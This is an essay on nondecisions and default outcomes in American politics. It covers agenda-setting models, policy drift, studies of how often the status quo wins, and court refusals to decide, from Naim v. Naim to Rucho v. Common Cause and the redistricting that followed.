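Testing for a nondecision is difficult mostly because researchers have to guess which issues might have arisen. *Beyond the visible policy agenda* (2018) avoids much of this guesswork by tracking problem definitions (ways of describing what is wrong) that reached the agenda and later disappeared. For example, when Americans cannot afford their medicines, the problem might be defined as what manufacturers charge or what insurers cover, and each definition points to a different remedy. "Drug prices" could stay on the agenda for years after one of these definitions had dropped out of the debate.

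The 2018 article counts a disappearance as a nondecision only when latent power mechanisms, such as anticipated reactions or control of information, caused it. Disappearances can have other causes, since people lose interest in old arguments and better descriptions sometimes replace worse ones. The article applies this approach to two cases in American policy, prescription drug prices and child care.

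The design answers Polsby's objection because someone in politics promoted the missing definition, and the record shows when it was present. The researcher can also look at what changed around the time it disappeared. But the method only works for ideas that reached the agenda at least once. It could not find the grievances in Springdale, and it may favour people who already had enough influence to get a hearing.

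### What a claim of nondecision needs

The pollution of Gary's river can be used to test the requirements. According to Greer, the city's steel mill discharged more than 600 million gallons of water a day, containing about a ton of cyanide, into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan. Yet water pollution had never been a public issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967. He promised an ordinance and won, but the city still did not pass one. U.S. Steel's presence may suggest that this was another nondecision.

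To claim that a nondecision took place, researchers must first show that somebody had a grievance. In Gary, the evidence of one is weaker for water pollution than for smoke. The city drew its drinking water from a point three miles out in the lake, and the current carried most of the mill's waste away from that point. The waste reached Chicago's water system three or four days after the mill discharged it. Gary's own water tasted of iron but was relatively safe. Chicago's residents had the strongest reason to complain but could not vote in Gary, and Gary's reformers put their effort into cleaning the air.

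Researchers must also show that someone could have blocked the demand. U.S. Steel clearly could have, since it dominated the local economy and city officials thought it might leave. But meeting this requirement proves little, because almost any town has somebody who could have stopped a proposal.

The most demanding part is a traceable route from the blocker to the silence. Greer gives several reasons for the city's failure to act, and only one leads clearly to the company:

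- During his first term Hatcher lacked a majority on the city council, and for three years he did not control the Board of Health.
- His senior aides gave water pollution a very low priority.
- There was no significant local pressure to act.
- Officials knew little about what was happening to the river.
- They had a "tacit fear" of a quarrel with U.S. Steel.

Some of these obstacles later disappeared, which makes it possible to judge how much they had mattered. In 1971 Hatcher was able to appoint a health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, who took a search warrant to the mill that June and collected samples from the river, the first city official to do so. The mill's superintendent called it a "raid". State and federal authorities did not respond to the results, and Hatcher gave Bornstein no further powers. Hatcher's new platform, published that April, had promised an ordinance only "if it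 seems advisable". He then gained a majority on the council and still took no action.

Lack of votes therefore cannot explain the later inaction, and Bornstein's samples make ignorance a less plausible explanation. Low priority, weak local pressure and fear of the company remain possible. To choose among them, a researcher would want a letter or an interview in which someone at City Hall explained why the promise had shrunk. A tacit fear may have left no such record, and nobody has fully answered this part of Wolfinger's objection.

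Finally, to support the claim, researchers need a comparable case in which the issue did arise. Another steel city is the obvious choice, but not every one is suitable. For example, Greer quotes the mayor of Youngstown, Ohio, asking why anyone should care about the river as long as it brought the barges down to the mills.

A better comparison is Gary's own response to the mill's air pollution. Under the same mayor, and with U.S. Steel still in town, the city made serious but only moderately successful efforts to control it. A court upheld a strong order from the city's air pollution board against the company. Fear of U.S. Steel did not prevent these efforts, so fear alone is unlikely to explain why the city did not act on the river's pollution. The more likely explanation is that Gary's residents breathed the smoke themselves, while most of the dirty water went to Chicago.

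## Who gets the outcome when no decision is made

Gary did not act against its air pollution until 1962, so the steel mill carried on as before. If an earlier council had limited the smoke, the same inaction would have kept the limit in force and protected the people who breathed the air, even if everyone had been just as wary of U.S. Steel. The effect of a nondecision depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody decides. Political scientists have built simple models to work out who gains from the default.

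### A gatekeeper on a line

Suppose a city council sets the strictness of its pollution rules on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (no discharges). Each member has a favourite point and prefers outcomes closer to it. The median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, wants 50. If the subject reaches the floor, any member can propose an amendment, and the council ends up at 50 because a majority prefers 50 to any alternative.

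The chair wants 70. She cannot stop amendments, but she can stop the council from taking up the subject, which makes her a gatekeeper. She therefore chooses between the existing rule and 50. Since 50 is 20 points from what she wants, she blocks whenever the existing rule is closer than that, which means anywhere between 50 and 90.

If the existing rule is at 80, it is 10 points from her favourite, 70, while the council's choice of 50 is 20 points away. She therefore blocks the subject, and the rule stays at 80 although a majority would rather have 50. If the existing rule is at 20, it is 50 points from her favourite, so she lets the subject through and the council moves the rule to 50. A tally of the council's votes, like Dahl's in New Haven, would not show her power, because no vote is held when she blocks a subject.

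Suppose the chair has no view about pollution and never opens the gate, perhaps because she thinks the state should deal with it. The existing rule then always stays in place. If that rule is at 20, the members who want less than 35 do better than they would have after an open vote, because they are closer to 20 than to 50. If it is at 80, the members who want more than 65 do better. Nobody gains if the rule is already at 50. The chair's motive is the same in each case, so it cannot explain which side benefits.

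Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 definition excludes this chair's refusals because she has no stake in the outcome. When the rule is lax, the mill's owners gain as much from her indifference as they would from a chair on their side, so their gain doesn't show that she favors them. A researcher could distinguish her from the chair who wants 70 only by watching what each does under several default rules. When the rule is at 20 or 95, the chair who wants 70 allows proposals to change it, while the indifferent chair still blocks them.

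### Blocking compared with vetoing

Gatekeeping can leave both sides worse off than they need to be. With the rule at 80, the chair and the median member would both prefer 65. But the chair will not bring a proposal to the council, because the council would amend it down to 50, which she likes less than 80.

Suppose she has a veto instead, so the council passes a rule first and she then accepts or rejects it. She would accept anything from 60 to 80, since every rule in that range is at least as close to 70 as the existing one. The council knows this and passes 60. The median member is now 10 points from his favourite instead of 30, and the chair is no worse off than before. At 61, both would be strictly better off than under the old rule.

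Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005) reached the same conclusion more generally in *Gatekeeping*. They found gatekeeping Pareto inferior to giving the same person a veto, meaning that the veto makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They then asked why any body that writes its own rules would adopt gatekeeping. They surveyed governmental institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights were rare or nonexistent, although political scientists routinely assume them in models.

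This is a problem for anyone who attributes a nondecision to a chair's formal right to bury proposals. The survey concerned written rights, so it doesn't show that chairs rarely bury proposals. The chair of the residents' board can leave a letter off the agenda without a rule that permits this.

Committees of the US Congress are the usual example of gatekeepers, but a majority of the House of Representatives can use a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee that is holding it up. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, therefore traced committees' power to the rules about who proposes, amends and vetoes, and in what order. The last stage matters a great deal because when the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a conference reconciles them, and committee members who sit in it get another chance to change the bill or let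 it die. This gives their colleagues less reason to force a bill out of a committee whose members can still weaken or block it later.

Party leaders are gatekeepers too. Kistner and Shor (2025), in *Opening the Gates*, start from a well-known theory that the majority party's power lies mainly in blocking bills it dislikes, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. They argue that organised interest groups can get their bills past this obstacle. If so, the status quo is hardest to change for people whom no such group represents.

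Adding to the agenda can also protect a default. In *Agenda Democracy*, Carpenter (2023) describes how Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, slowed a constitutional amendment for the direct election of senators by tying it to federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators could not accept. If Depew was sincere, he had brought race into the debate. The political scientist William Riker thought he was being tactical, in which case he had denied the public a simple vote on a change that many wanted. State legislatures went on choosing senators until 1913.

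### Why a proposer may want a bad default

The chair in the first model could only say no. Many officials have a different advantage because only they can make a proposal, which voters must accept or reject. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who put a budget to local residents in a referendum. If the residents reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law.

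The scale from 0 to 100 now represents the size of a school budget. The superintendent wants 75 and needs the support of a voter who wants 50. If the default is 40, a failed proposal leaves the voter 10 points below the budget she wants, so she will accept anything up to 60, which is 10 points above it. The superintendent proposes 60 and gets it. If the default is 20, she will accept anything up to 80, so the superintendent proposes the 75 he wants and gets it.

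For defaults below 50, the highest budget the voter will accept is 100 minus the default. Each point off the default therefore lets the superintendent ask for one more point, until he reaches 75 and has no reason to ask for more. A school with no money would be a disaster for the voter, and the superintendent can use that prospect to get a large budget. His threat depends on being the only person who can make a proposal. If anyone else could put 50 on the ballot, the voter could reject his budget and wait for that one.

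The table compares the three arrangements. With an open vote, the outcome would be 50 in every row. If the gate never opened, the default would stay in place.

| Default outcome | Gatekeeper who wants 70 | Veto holder who wants 70 | Sole proposer who wants 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 (blocked) | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 (blocked) | 60 | 75 |
| 95 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

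In their basic model, Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the proposer wants as much spending as possible. They concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If voters must approve every dollar, a "no" vote leaves the school with nothing, even though the rule looks like a strong protection.

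Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. If it is bad enough, the department can win approval for a replacement so lavish that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. On ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size should not depend on the state of the old one. They treated the default, here the old bridge, as outside the department's control, but a department that could let its bridges decay would have a reason to do so.

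Oregon's school districts offered a way to test the theory. Each district could raise a certain amount without a vote, and state law based that amount on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6 percent a year. Districts that had spent little in 1916 faced a default near zero six decades later, for reasons unrelated to their current needs. The theory predicts that those districts will spend more, other things being equal. If proposers had to compete, the old figure should make no difference.

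The state then changed the rule so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected the budget could still spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts, because the default changed while the districts stayed the same, although other things in Oregon may also have changed in those years.

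The default matters less if the proposer can make repeated proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes a series of proposals, fitting each one to whatever the last vote left in place. She gets her favourite outcome wherever policy started, even though the voters can foresee what she will do. The result requires a richer set of choices than points on a single line. With policy at 50 on the line, no proposal nearer to 75 can win a majority. But if members are dividing a sum of money, a proposer can often offer most of them a little more at the expense of the rest, then do the same with a different majority. How much a default matters therefore depends on who may make proposals and how often.

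### When the default moves by itself

In the models, the default stays the same while people decide whether to change it. In practice, prices rise and people live longer, so a rule that nobody changes can come to have quite different effects. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this drift, now usually known as policy drift. Scholars who missed it had concluded that the American welfare state survived the late twentieth century largely intact. Hacker compared them with the pluralists of the 1950s and 1960s, who also measured power by looking at decisions. He agreed that most programmes had resisted radical cuts, but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. For example, private health insurance was reaching fewer people by the early 1990s, and opponents of a larger government role defeated the attempt to make up for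 this. A scholar who counted only changes to existing programmes would have recorded neither the loss of coverage nor the defeat.

The federal minimum wage is the standard example. Congress sets it in dollars, and no formula adjusts it for inflation. It has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, the longest period without an increase since Congress created it in 1938. By mid-2025, prices had risen by half according to the official consumer price index, so $7.25 bought what about $4.83 had bought in 2009. The 1968 minimum of $1.60 was worth about $14.80 in 2025 prices, roughly twice the present rate.

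An earlier gap between federal minimum wage increases had the same effect. *Revolving Gridlock*, a history of policy from Carter to Clinton, notes that when George H. W. Bush ran for president in 1988, Congress had not passed an increase since 1977. The final step of that increase brought the wage to $3.35 in 1981. By the time the next increase arrived in 1990, inflation had reduced the wage's value by nearly a third.

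The gatekeeper model shows why drift is attractive to people who could not win a vote. Suppose the scale measures the real value of the minimum wage, which is 50 today. The median member of Congress wants to keep it there, while a gatekeeper wants 30. She cannot get a majority to cut it, but if inflation takes it down to 40, she can block any update, because 40 is closer to 30 than 50 is. She can keep blocking as it falls past 30, the value she prefers, and will not want to allow a vote until it drops below 10. The real minimum wage falls without Congress voting for a cut or any member having to defend one.

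Hacker accepted that drift can be wholly inadvertent, and he warned against assuming that social programmes ought to adjust to every new risk. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) add that American institutions make it hard to update a law even when nobody is working to stop it, and that legislators may simply have other priorities. Still, they hold that "authoritative inaction does not preserve the status quo", whatever the reason for it. Anyone describing what a nondecision preserves therefore has to say whether they mean the text of the law or its effects. Whether inaction looks neutral can depend on the baseline, the state of affairs against which people judge a change.

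Drift also gives the people it hurts reasons to organise. Galvin and Hacker found that groups who could not get an outdated law changed tended to seek action elsewhere and accept a second-best solution. The minimum wage fits this pattern, since about thirty states have set their own minimums above the federal one. The federal freeze now matters most to low-paid workers in the remaining states. Economists disagree about how many of them would lose hours or jobs if the rate went up.

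In an article on political stalemate, The American Prospect argued that "gridlock is not neutral" and described drift as "anything but benign". The first claim is easier to defend than the second. Drift weakened American labour law and health coverage, but it expanded two other programmes that Galvin and Hacker studied, cash welfare and federal disability insurance. Congress overhauled welfare in 1996, while disability insurance kept growing without a major revision. Inaction on those programmes hurt people who wanted them to stay small.

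### How often the status quo wins

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the federal government adopted each one within four years. The government adopted about 30 percent of the changes that a narrow majority of the public favoured. It adopted about 43 percent of those that 80 percent favoured, so even changes with overwhelming support failed more often than they succeeded.

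Affluent Americans also failed more often than not to get the changes they wanted, but they were much better at blocking changes they opposed. A proposal that four in five of them supported had about a 45 percent chance of adoption, compared with about 18 percent when only one in five supported it. Gilens and Page also concluded, more controversially, that once they took account of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no independent influence.

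Most of the replies concern this last conclusion. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that majorities of the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time, a small advantage. Peter Enns had argued in 2015 that when the two groups want the same things, policy will match what the middle class wants regardless of whose views influence politicians. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get what they want in this way, but reply that agreement with the powerful is not the same as influence.

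Omar Bashir, also writing in 2015, criticized the statistics because the preferences of average and affluent citizens move together so closely that the method could easily miss real influence by average citizens. The model also explained only a small part of why some proposals passed and others failed. His criticism makes it unsafe to conclude that average citizens have no influence. It doesn't affect the simpler figures of 30 and 43 percent, because these come from comparing what the public wanted with what happened.

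Those figures are hard to interpret, though. A person can tell a pollster that she favours a proposal without caring much about it, and four years is a short time for a large reform. Two chambers, a presidential veto and the Senate's rules on debate would hold back many changes even if every citizen had equal influence. The figures also don't show who benefits when a proposal fails. If the existing policy is generous to poor people, they are better off when a majority fails to cut it.

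The list of proposals also came from opinion polls, so it mostly covers ideas that somebody had already made public. A grievance like the one in Springdale would not be on it. Carpenter complains that political scientists have documented unequal responses to public opinion at length but have only recently begun to identify bias in the agenda as a main cause. If that bias excludes more of what ordinary people want than of what affluent people want, Gilens and Page's data understate the advantage of the affluent.

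### Defaults that protect the weaker side

In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed letting younger workers put part of their Social Security taxes into private accounts. His party controlled both chambers of Congress, but neither voted on the plan. The existing pensions continued, and because Congress had indexed them to prices in the 1970s, they did not lose purchasing power through inaction as the minimum wage did.

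According to a common explanation that Hacker summarises, such programmes survive because cutting them imposes a large loss on people who will notice it, for a small gain to everyone else. That makes pensioners a doubtful example of a weak group, since they are numerous and vote. Still, many of them depend on the programme for most of their income, and a Congress that decided more easily could have put that income at risk.

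If the jury in a criminal trial cannot agree, it convicts nobody, so the default favours the defendant, who is usually much weaker than the state prosecuting her. The protection may be temporary, because prosecutors can often try her again. The people who designed the procedure chose this default knowing that some juries would fail to decide, and preferring that the prosecution bear the consequences. A court can also create a default with a ruling that stays in force until someone changes it.

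Some laws expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew them, so inaction ends the existing rule. In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another gun bill, but it then rejected the whole bill, and the House never voted on renewal. The ban expired that September without opponents having to repeal it.

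When a law has an expiry date, inaction can limit the government's power over individuals or take support away from poor families. In March 2020, Congress let a Patriot Act provision expire. It had allowed investigators to obtain business records in national security cases, and they could still use it in investigations already under way. Congress also enlarged the child tax credit for 2021 only, and the larger payments stopped when legislators did not extend them. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022. Other pandemic aid ended around the same time, so the smaller credit accounts for only part of the increase.

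An expiry date might seem to solve the problem of nondecisions, since it forces legislators to face a question they would rather avoid. A 1976 bill would have required Congress to reauthorise government programmes at least every five years, after reviewing each one from scratch. The aim was to end those that were no longer useful.

Romer and Rosenthal doubted that a default budget of zero would work as intended. Few members of Congress would let the courts or national defence run out of money. If committees were too busy to examine the agencies' proposals closely, an agency could make Congress choose between a large budget and none, as the superintendent does with the voter. They concluded that, for important programmes, a default above zero would control spending better as long as the agencies wrote the proposals.

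## What a court leaves in place when it declines to decide

Legislators can choose a default when they write a law, for example by giving it an expiry date, but a judge who turns a case away usually has to accept the default she finds. The plaintiff came to court because a statute, an official or another person is harming him, and if she won't rule, the harm ordinarily continues. But American courts can decline in several ways, and what stays in force depends on which one they use.

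### What governs after a dismissal

Most people who reach the US Supreme Court do so by asking for certiorari, the justices' agreement to review a lower court's ruling. Unless at least four of the nine justices vote to take the case, the ruling stands, whichever side won. In October 2014 the justices refused to hear appeals from five states seeking to restore bans on same-sex marriage that lower courts had struck down. The refusal ended the bans, and couples in some of those states married the same day. If the lower courts had upheld the bans, the same refusal would have kept them in force.

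When a trial court dismisses a suit at the start, there is no earlier ruling to leave in place. The challenged statute stays in force, or the official keeps doing what the plaintiff complained of. In a private dispute, whoever already has the advantage keeps it. If a court refused to hear a suit about parking at the apartment building, for example, the owners of the large flats would keep their spaces.

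| What the court does | What governs afterwards | Who may still rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to review a lower court's ruling | That ruling, whichever way it went | Any court that gets the same question in another case |
| Finds that the plaintiff is the wrong person to sue, or has sued too early | The challenged statute or official act | The same court, once a suitable plaintiff sues |
| Waits for a state court to rule first | The statute or act, unless a judge suspends it in the meantime | The state court, and perhaps the federal court later |
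| Calls the matter a political question | The statute or act, or the decision of another branch of government | Usually no federal court, but sometimes a state court under state law |
| Decides the case but accepts another body's answer to part of it | That body's answer, right or wrong | The other body, if it changes its mind |
| Cancels a lower court's ruling and sends the case back | In principle, whatever governed before that ruling | The lower court |
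| Turns away a quarrel between private parties | Whatever advantage one of them already has | Another court or an arbitrator with power to hear it |

A "political question" is one that federal judges hold they have no authority to answer, even if someone has violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court set out six signs of a political question in 1962, which Dimino (2020) lists in *You've Got (Political) Questions?*. The most important are that the Constitution gives the matter to another branch and that judges have no workable standard for resolving it. Judges still disagree about how to recognise a political question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine*, and the Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

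Dimino's example is a disputed election to the House of Representatives. A federal appeals court refused to say who had won because the Constitution makes each chamber the judge of its own members' elections. The standard was simple in that the candidate with more votes should have had the seat. But the court left in place the Democratic-majority House's decision to seat the Democrat.

### Naim v. Naim

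Ham Say Naim, a Chinese sailor, left his ship in 1942 and stayed in the United States. Ten years later he married Ruby Elaine, a white woman, in North Carolina because Virginia forbade the marriage. They then went to live in Virginia. When the marriage failed, she asked a judge in Portsmouth for a divorce or an annulment. The judge annulled the marriage under Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924, which voided marriages between white people and people of other races.

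*Principled Expediency* (Dorr, 1998) uses the justices' private papers to reconstruct what followed. Naim's lawyer, David Carliner, wanted the annulment because a divorce would not have let him challenge a racial law. He expected to lose in Virginia's highest court, and did. Its judges found nothing in the Constitution that prevented a state from acting to avoid "a mongrel breed of citizens". Carliner then appealed to the US Supreme Court.

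The appeal in *Naim* arrived in 1955, a year after the Court had declared segregated schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Southern politicians were organising to resist that ruling, and many of them warned that mixed schools would lead to mixed marriages. The justices had already turned down Linnie Jackson's challenge to Alabama's ban on such marriages, but she had petitioned for certiorari, which they were free to refuse. *Naim* was an appeal of a kind that a 1925 law required the Court to decide unless it raised no substantial federal question.

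The justices' law clerks saw the difficulty. Justice Harold Burton's clerk thought it would be "wise judicial policy to duck this question for a time", but did not think the Court could honestly call Naim's claim insubstantial.

On 4 November 1955, Justice Felix Frankfurter read his colleagues a memorandum saying he faced a conflict between moral considerations and technical legal ones. He would have refused the case if it had come as a petition for certiorari, because the justices may weigh the public consequences of taking such a case. He argued that the Court had in practice come to treat appeals in much the same way. He also argued that marriage laws in both North and South rested on long history and deep feeling, and that the demand for an answer was not yet too strong for the Court to refuse. He did not claim that the question was obviously insubstantial.

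The moral consideration was *Brown*. According to Johnson's *The Active Vices* (2023), Frankfurter feared that deciding *Naim* so soon afterwards would put the Court's prestige at risk. Some opponents of the bans on interracial marriage shared this fear. Philip Elman, a government lawyer, thought Virginia's law was clearly unconstitutional but that it was a bad time to bring the case. The NAACP, which had won *Brown*, did not join the brief, and its chief lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, was unhappy about the timing.

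The justices first voted five to four to dismiss the appeal, then held the case over for a week. At the next conference, seven of them agreed to cancel the Virginia ruling and send the case back. Their stated reason, in the first *Naim v. Naim* order (1955), was that the record did not show clearly enough how the couple were connected to Virginia when they married and when they returned, so they could not consider the marriage law "in clean-cut and concrete form".

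The Supreme Court of Virginia refused to obey the U.S. Supreme Court's order, which would have given Naim another hearing in Portsmouth. In *Naim v. Naim* (1956), the Virginia judges replied that the facts were undisputed, that the record was adequate and that they had no procedure for reopening the case. They were probably right about the record. They stated in their opinion that Ruby Naim lived in Virginia and that the couple had gone to North Carolina to evade Virginia's law. Clerks for two U.S. Supreme Court justices had also concluded that nothing in the record prevented a decision. A Richmond newspaper praised the refusal as resistance to the U.S. Supreme Court.

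Carliner asked the justices to recall the case and hear it, but in March 1956 they voted five to four against him. In its two-sentence order, *Naim v. Naim* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Virginia's reply had left the case "devoid of a properly presented federal question". Chief Justice Earl Warren had his clerk draft a dissent calling the dismissal "completely impermissible" but did not publish it. Neither order mentions *Brown* or the reasons Frankfurter had given in private, so outsiders had no argument about timing to rebut.

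The annulment therefore stood, and so did the Racial Integrity Act. Ruby Naim's lawyer counted 29 states with bans on interracial marriage at the time. Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving under its ban in 1959, and the state's highest court treated the outcome of *Naim* as support when it upheld the law. Sixteen states still had bans when the Supreme Court unanimously struck them down in *Loving v. Virginia* in June 1967. Legislatures in other states had repealed theirs in the meantime, which helped some couples but not the Lovings.

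Dorr holds that Frankfurter extended the life of these laws by eleven years. That assumes the Court would have ruled against them in 1956. Five justices didn't want to hear the case, and some of them might have upheld the Act if forced to decide. Carliner had also not challenged the eugenic theory that Virginia used to justify the Act. The Court certainly denied Naim a hearing that it had a legal duty to give him.

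The case fits the 1970 definition of a nondecision better than most judicial refusals do, because the justices had their own interests to protect, namely the Court's standing and the school ruling. But the people in Virginia who gained from the refusal to decide included many who were fighting that ruling.

### Complaints sent back to the people who benefit

A court that declines a case often adds that the plaintiff should take his complaint to the voters or the legislature. This can be sound advice, but it is of little use when the people who gain from the wrong control the body that could correct it, and the wrong keeps them in control. In that case, the longer the court's refusal lasts, the less chance the plaintiff has of winning by the route the court recommends.

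*Giles v. Harris* (1903) is the plainest case. Jackson Giles, a black man in Alabama, complained that registrars would not put black citizens on the voting rolls and asked a federal court to order them to. The Supreme Court refused. *Political Questions and the Guarantee Clause* (Weinberg, 1994) quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's reasoning that if white Alabamians really had conspired to keep black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". Holmes thought an order would achieve nothing unless the Court was ready to supervise elections in Alabama through its own officers. He concluded that relief from a great political wrong had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches of the national government.

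Giles complained that he had no say among the people of the state. Holmes had reason to worry about enforcement, since neither Congress nor the president was likely to send anyone to Alabama in 1903 to carry out a judge's order. That can explain why the justices expected an order to fail, but the electorate that had shut Giles out was still not a plausible source of help. Congress was a better suggestion, because Alabama's registrars did not control who voted for most of its members, and it passed an effective remedy in 1965.

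Old maps created a less violent version of the trap. By 1946, Illinois had used the same congressional districts since 1901, while Chicago grew. The largest district had about 914,000 people and the smallest about 112,000, and each elected one member. Rural residents gained eight times the influence without anyone having voted for it, because legislators left the lines alone as the population changed, a process called policy drift.

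Kenneth Colegrove, a political scientist who lived in one of the large districts, sued. In *Colegrove v. Green* the Supreme Court refused to intervene, by four votes to three. Frankfurter, writing for three of the four, warned judges to stay out of a "political thicket" and told voters to elect better state legislatures or appeal to Congress. But many state legislatures were also elected from outdated districts, and fixing those would have required members to vote away seats they owed to the old lines.

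Tennessee's legislators had not redrawn their own districts since 1901 either, although the state constitution required it every ten years. By 1960, little more than a third of the voters could elect a majority of the state senate. Charles Baker, an official in the county that includes Memphis, sued, and in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Court ruled by six votes to two, with Frankfurter dissenting, that federal judges could hear the complaint. Justice Tom Clark agreed because he could find no other practical remedy for the majority of voters, who had no procedure for putting a reform on the ballot themselves.

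*Baker* did not define a fair map. Two years later the Court required districts of roughly equal population, and within a few years legislators had redrawn maps in nearly every state. The speed of the change suggests that the old districts had lasted because of who controlled the legislatures, not because voters were content with them. Weinberg argues that in 1903 the Court had as much power as in 1962 but was unwilling to use it. She adds that by the 1960s the political branches were also prepared to enforce an expanded right to vote, which Holmes could not have counted on.

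The marriage ban in *Naim* was not self-locking in this strict sense, because a ban on interracial marriage doesn't decide who sits in the legislature, and some legislatures repealed theirs. In Virginia, though, other laws kept most black residents from voting, which left few people who could push for repeal.

### Rucho and the maps that followed

After *Baker*, legislators had to draw districts with equal populations, but they could still choose the lines to help their own party. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered two such maps in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, one drawn by Republicans in North Carolina and the other by Democrats in Maryland. A Republican legislator in charge of the North Carolina map had openly proposed a plan that would elect ten Republicans and three Democrats, because he did not think eleven and two was possible.

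The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal judges have no authority to decide whether a map is too partisan. Chief Justice John Roberts did not defend either map, and he accepted that the results of extreme partisanship can reasonably seem unjust. He reasoned that because politicians who draw districts may take some account of politics, a judge would have to decide how much is too much. A fair map might be one that gives each party seats in proportion to its votes, creates more close races, or keeps towns together, and Roberts found nothing in the Constitution that would let a judge choose among these ideas of fairness. He pointed to other remedies in state constitutions, independent commissions and Congress.

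Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that lower courts had already found a workable test. Those courts asked whether the mapmakers had meant to entrench their party, whether they had substantially succeeded, and whether they had any legitimate explanation. An expert had used a computer to draw 3,000 maps of North Carolina by the state's own neutral criteria. Under each one, voters would have elected at least one more Democrat than under the real map. A judge could compare the real map with what the state would probably have produced without the partisan aim, and would not have to define perfect fairness.

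She also thought Roberts's remedies would often fail. Lawmakers who owe their seats to a map are unlikely to replace it, and in most states, including these two, voters cannot put a reform on the ballot without the legislature. The same problem had troubled Clark in *Baker*.

*Rucho* differed from the earlier political question dismissals that Fallon compares it with in *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum*. In those cases, the justices left the training of the National Guard to Congress and the president, and the procedure of impeachment trials to the Senate. In *Rucho*, they named no other institution responsible for enforcing the constitutional rights that the challengers relied on.

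The form of the refusal also mattered because federal trial courts had ruled against both maps. If the justices had left those rulings alone, both states would have had to draw new districts. Instead they took the cases and ordered the lower courts to dismiss them. The legislatures' maps therefore stayed in force, and in each state the party that had drawn the map benefited.

Events in North Carolina since then come close to an experiment. In February 2022 the state's supreme court held that extreme partisan maps violated the state constitution. That November, under a congressional map approved by judges, the state elected seven Republicans and seven Democrats. Voters also gave Republicans a majority on the state supreme court. In April 2023 the new majority reversed the ruling and held, with reasoning like that in *Rucho*, that judges could not decide the question. Legislators then redrew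 the map, and in 2024 the state elected ten Republicans and four Democrats.

A three-seat shift in a closely divided state is hard to explain without the new district lines, although other things also changed in the two years between the elections. Legislators redrew the map again in October 2025 to weaken one of the four remaining Democrats.

Judges in other states have used the opening that Roberts left them. Pennsylvania's supreme court had already struck down a Republican map in 2018, and the state's delegation went from thirteen Republicans and five Democrats to nine of each. In 2022, judges in New York and Maryland threw out maps drawn by Democrats. Utah's voters approved limits on partisan maps in 2018, which the legislature then weakened. The state's supreme court sided with the voters in 2024, and in November 2025 a judge adopted a map with a district that Democrats were likely to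 win. Some voters therefore still have a remedy, depending on their state's constitution, who sits on its highest court and whether citizens can propose laws.

In August 2025, after President Donald Trump urged them to act, Texas Republicans replaced the state's four-year-old congressional map in the hope of gaining five seats. California's Democrats responded with a plan to redraw their own state's map. An independent commission, the sort of reform Roberts had pointed to, had drawn that map, and in November 2025 voters replaced it with one meant to gain Democrats about as many seats. Republicans in Missouri also drew a new map. A party that gives up the advantage in a state it controls may lose seats nationally to a rival that doesn't, so even people who support reform have a reason to resist it in a single state.

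The Texas map also showed that, since *Rucho*, a partisan motive can help a state defend its districts in federal court, even though the justices had called that motive troubling in 2019. Federal judges can still strike down districts that sort voters by race, and a panel blocked the map because it thought legislators had probably done this. The state's defence was that they had sought partisan advantage. In December 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas use the map.

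Voters in Texas and California will use the new maps in a general election for the first time in November 2026, so it is not yet known how many seats the maps will shift. The parties' gains and losses in Congress may partly offset each other, but a Democratic voter in a redrawn Texas district or a Republican voter in a redrawn California district would still have a representative chosen largely by the other party's mapmakers.

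### Who says that a question is political

In *The Secret Life of the Political Question Doctrine*, Seidman (2004) argues that judges must resolve political questions to apply a doctrine meant to let them avoid such questions. In *Rucho*, for example, the five justices took a side in a dispute about who should hold power when they addressed whether mapmakers should answer to judges or only to voters. People who thought that politicians had rigged the elections would not have accepted a claim that the justices were leaving politics to the politicians.

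Seidman goes further and calls the search for a legal rule that separates political questions from others a fool's errand. That may be too pessimistic about some cases. The Constitution gives the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments, so a judge who defers to the Senate on that basis is relying on the text, whatever the political effects. His objection is harder to answer where no text names another decision-maker, as in *Rucho*.

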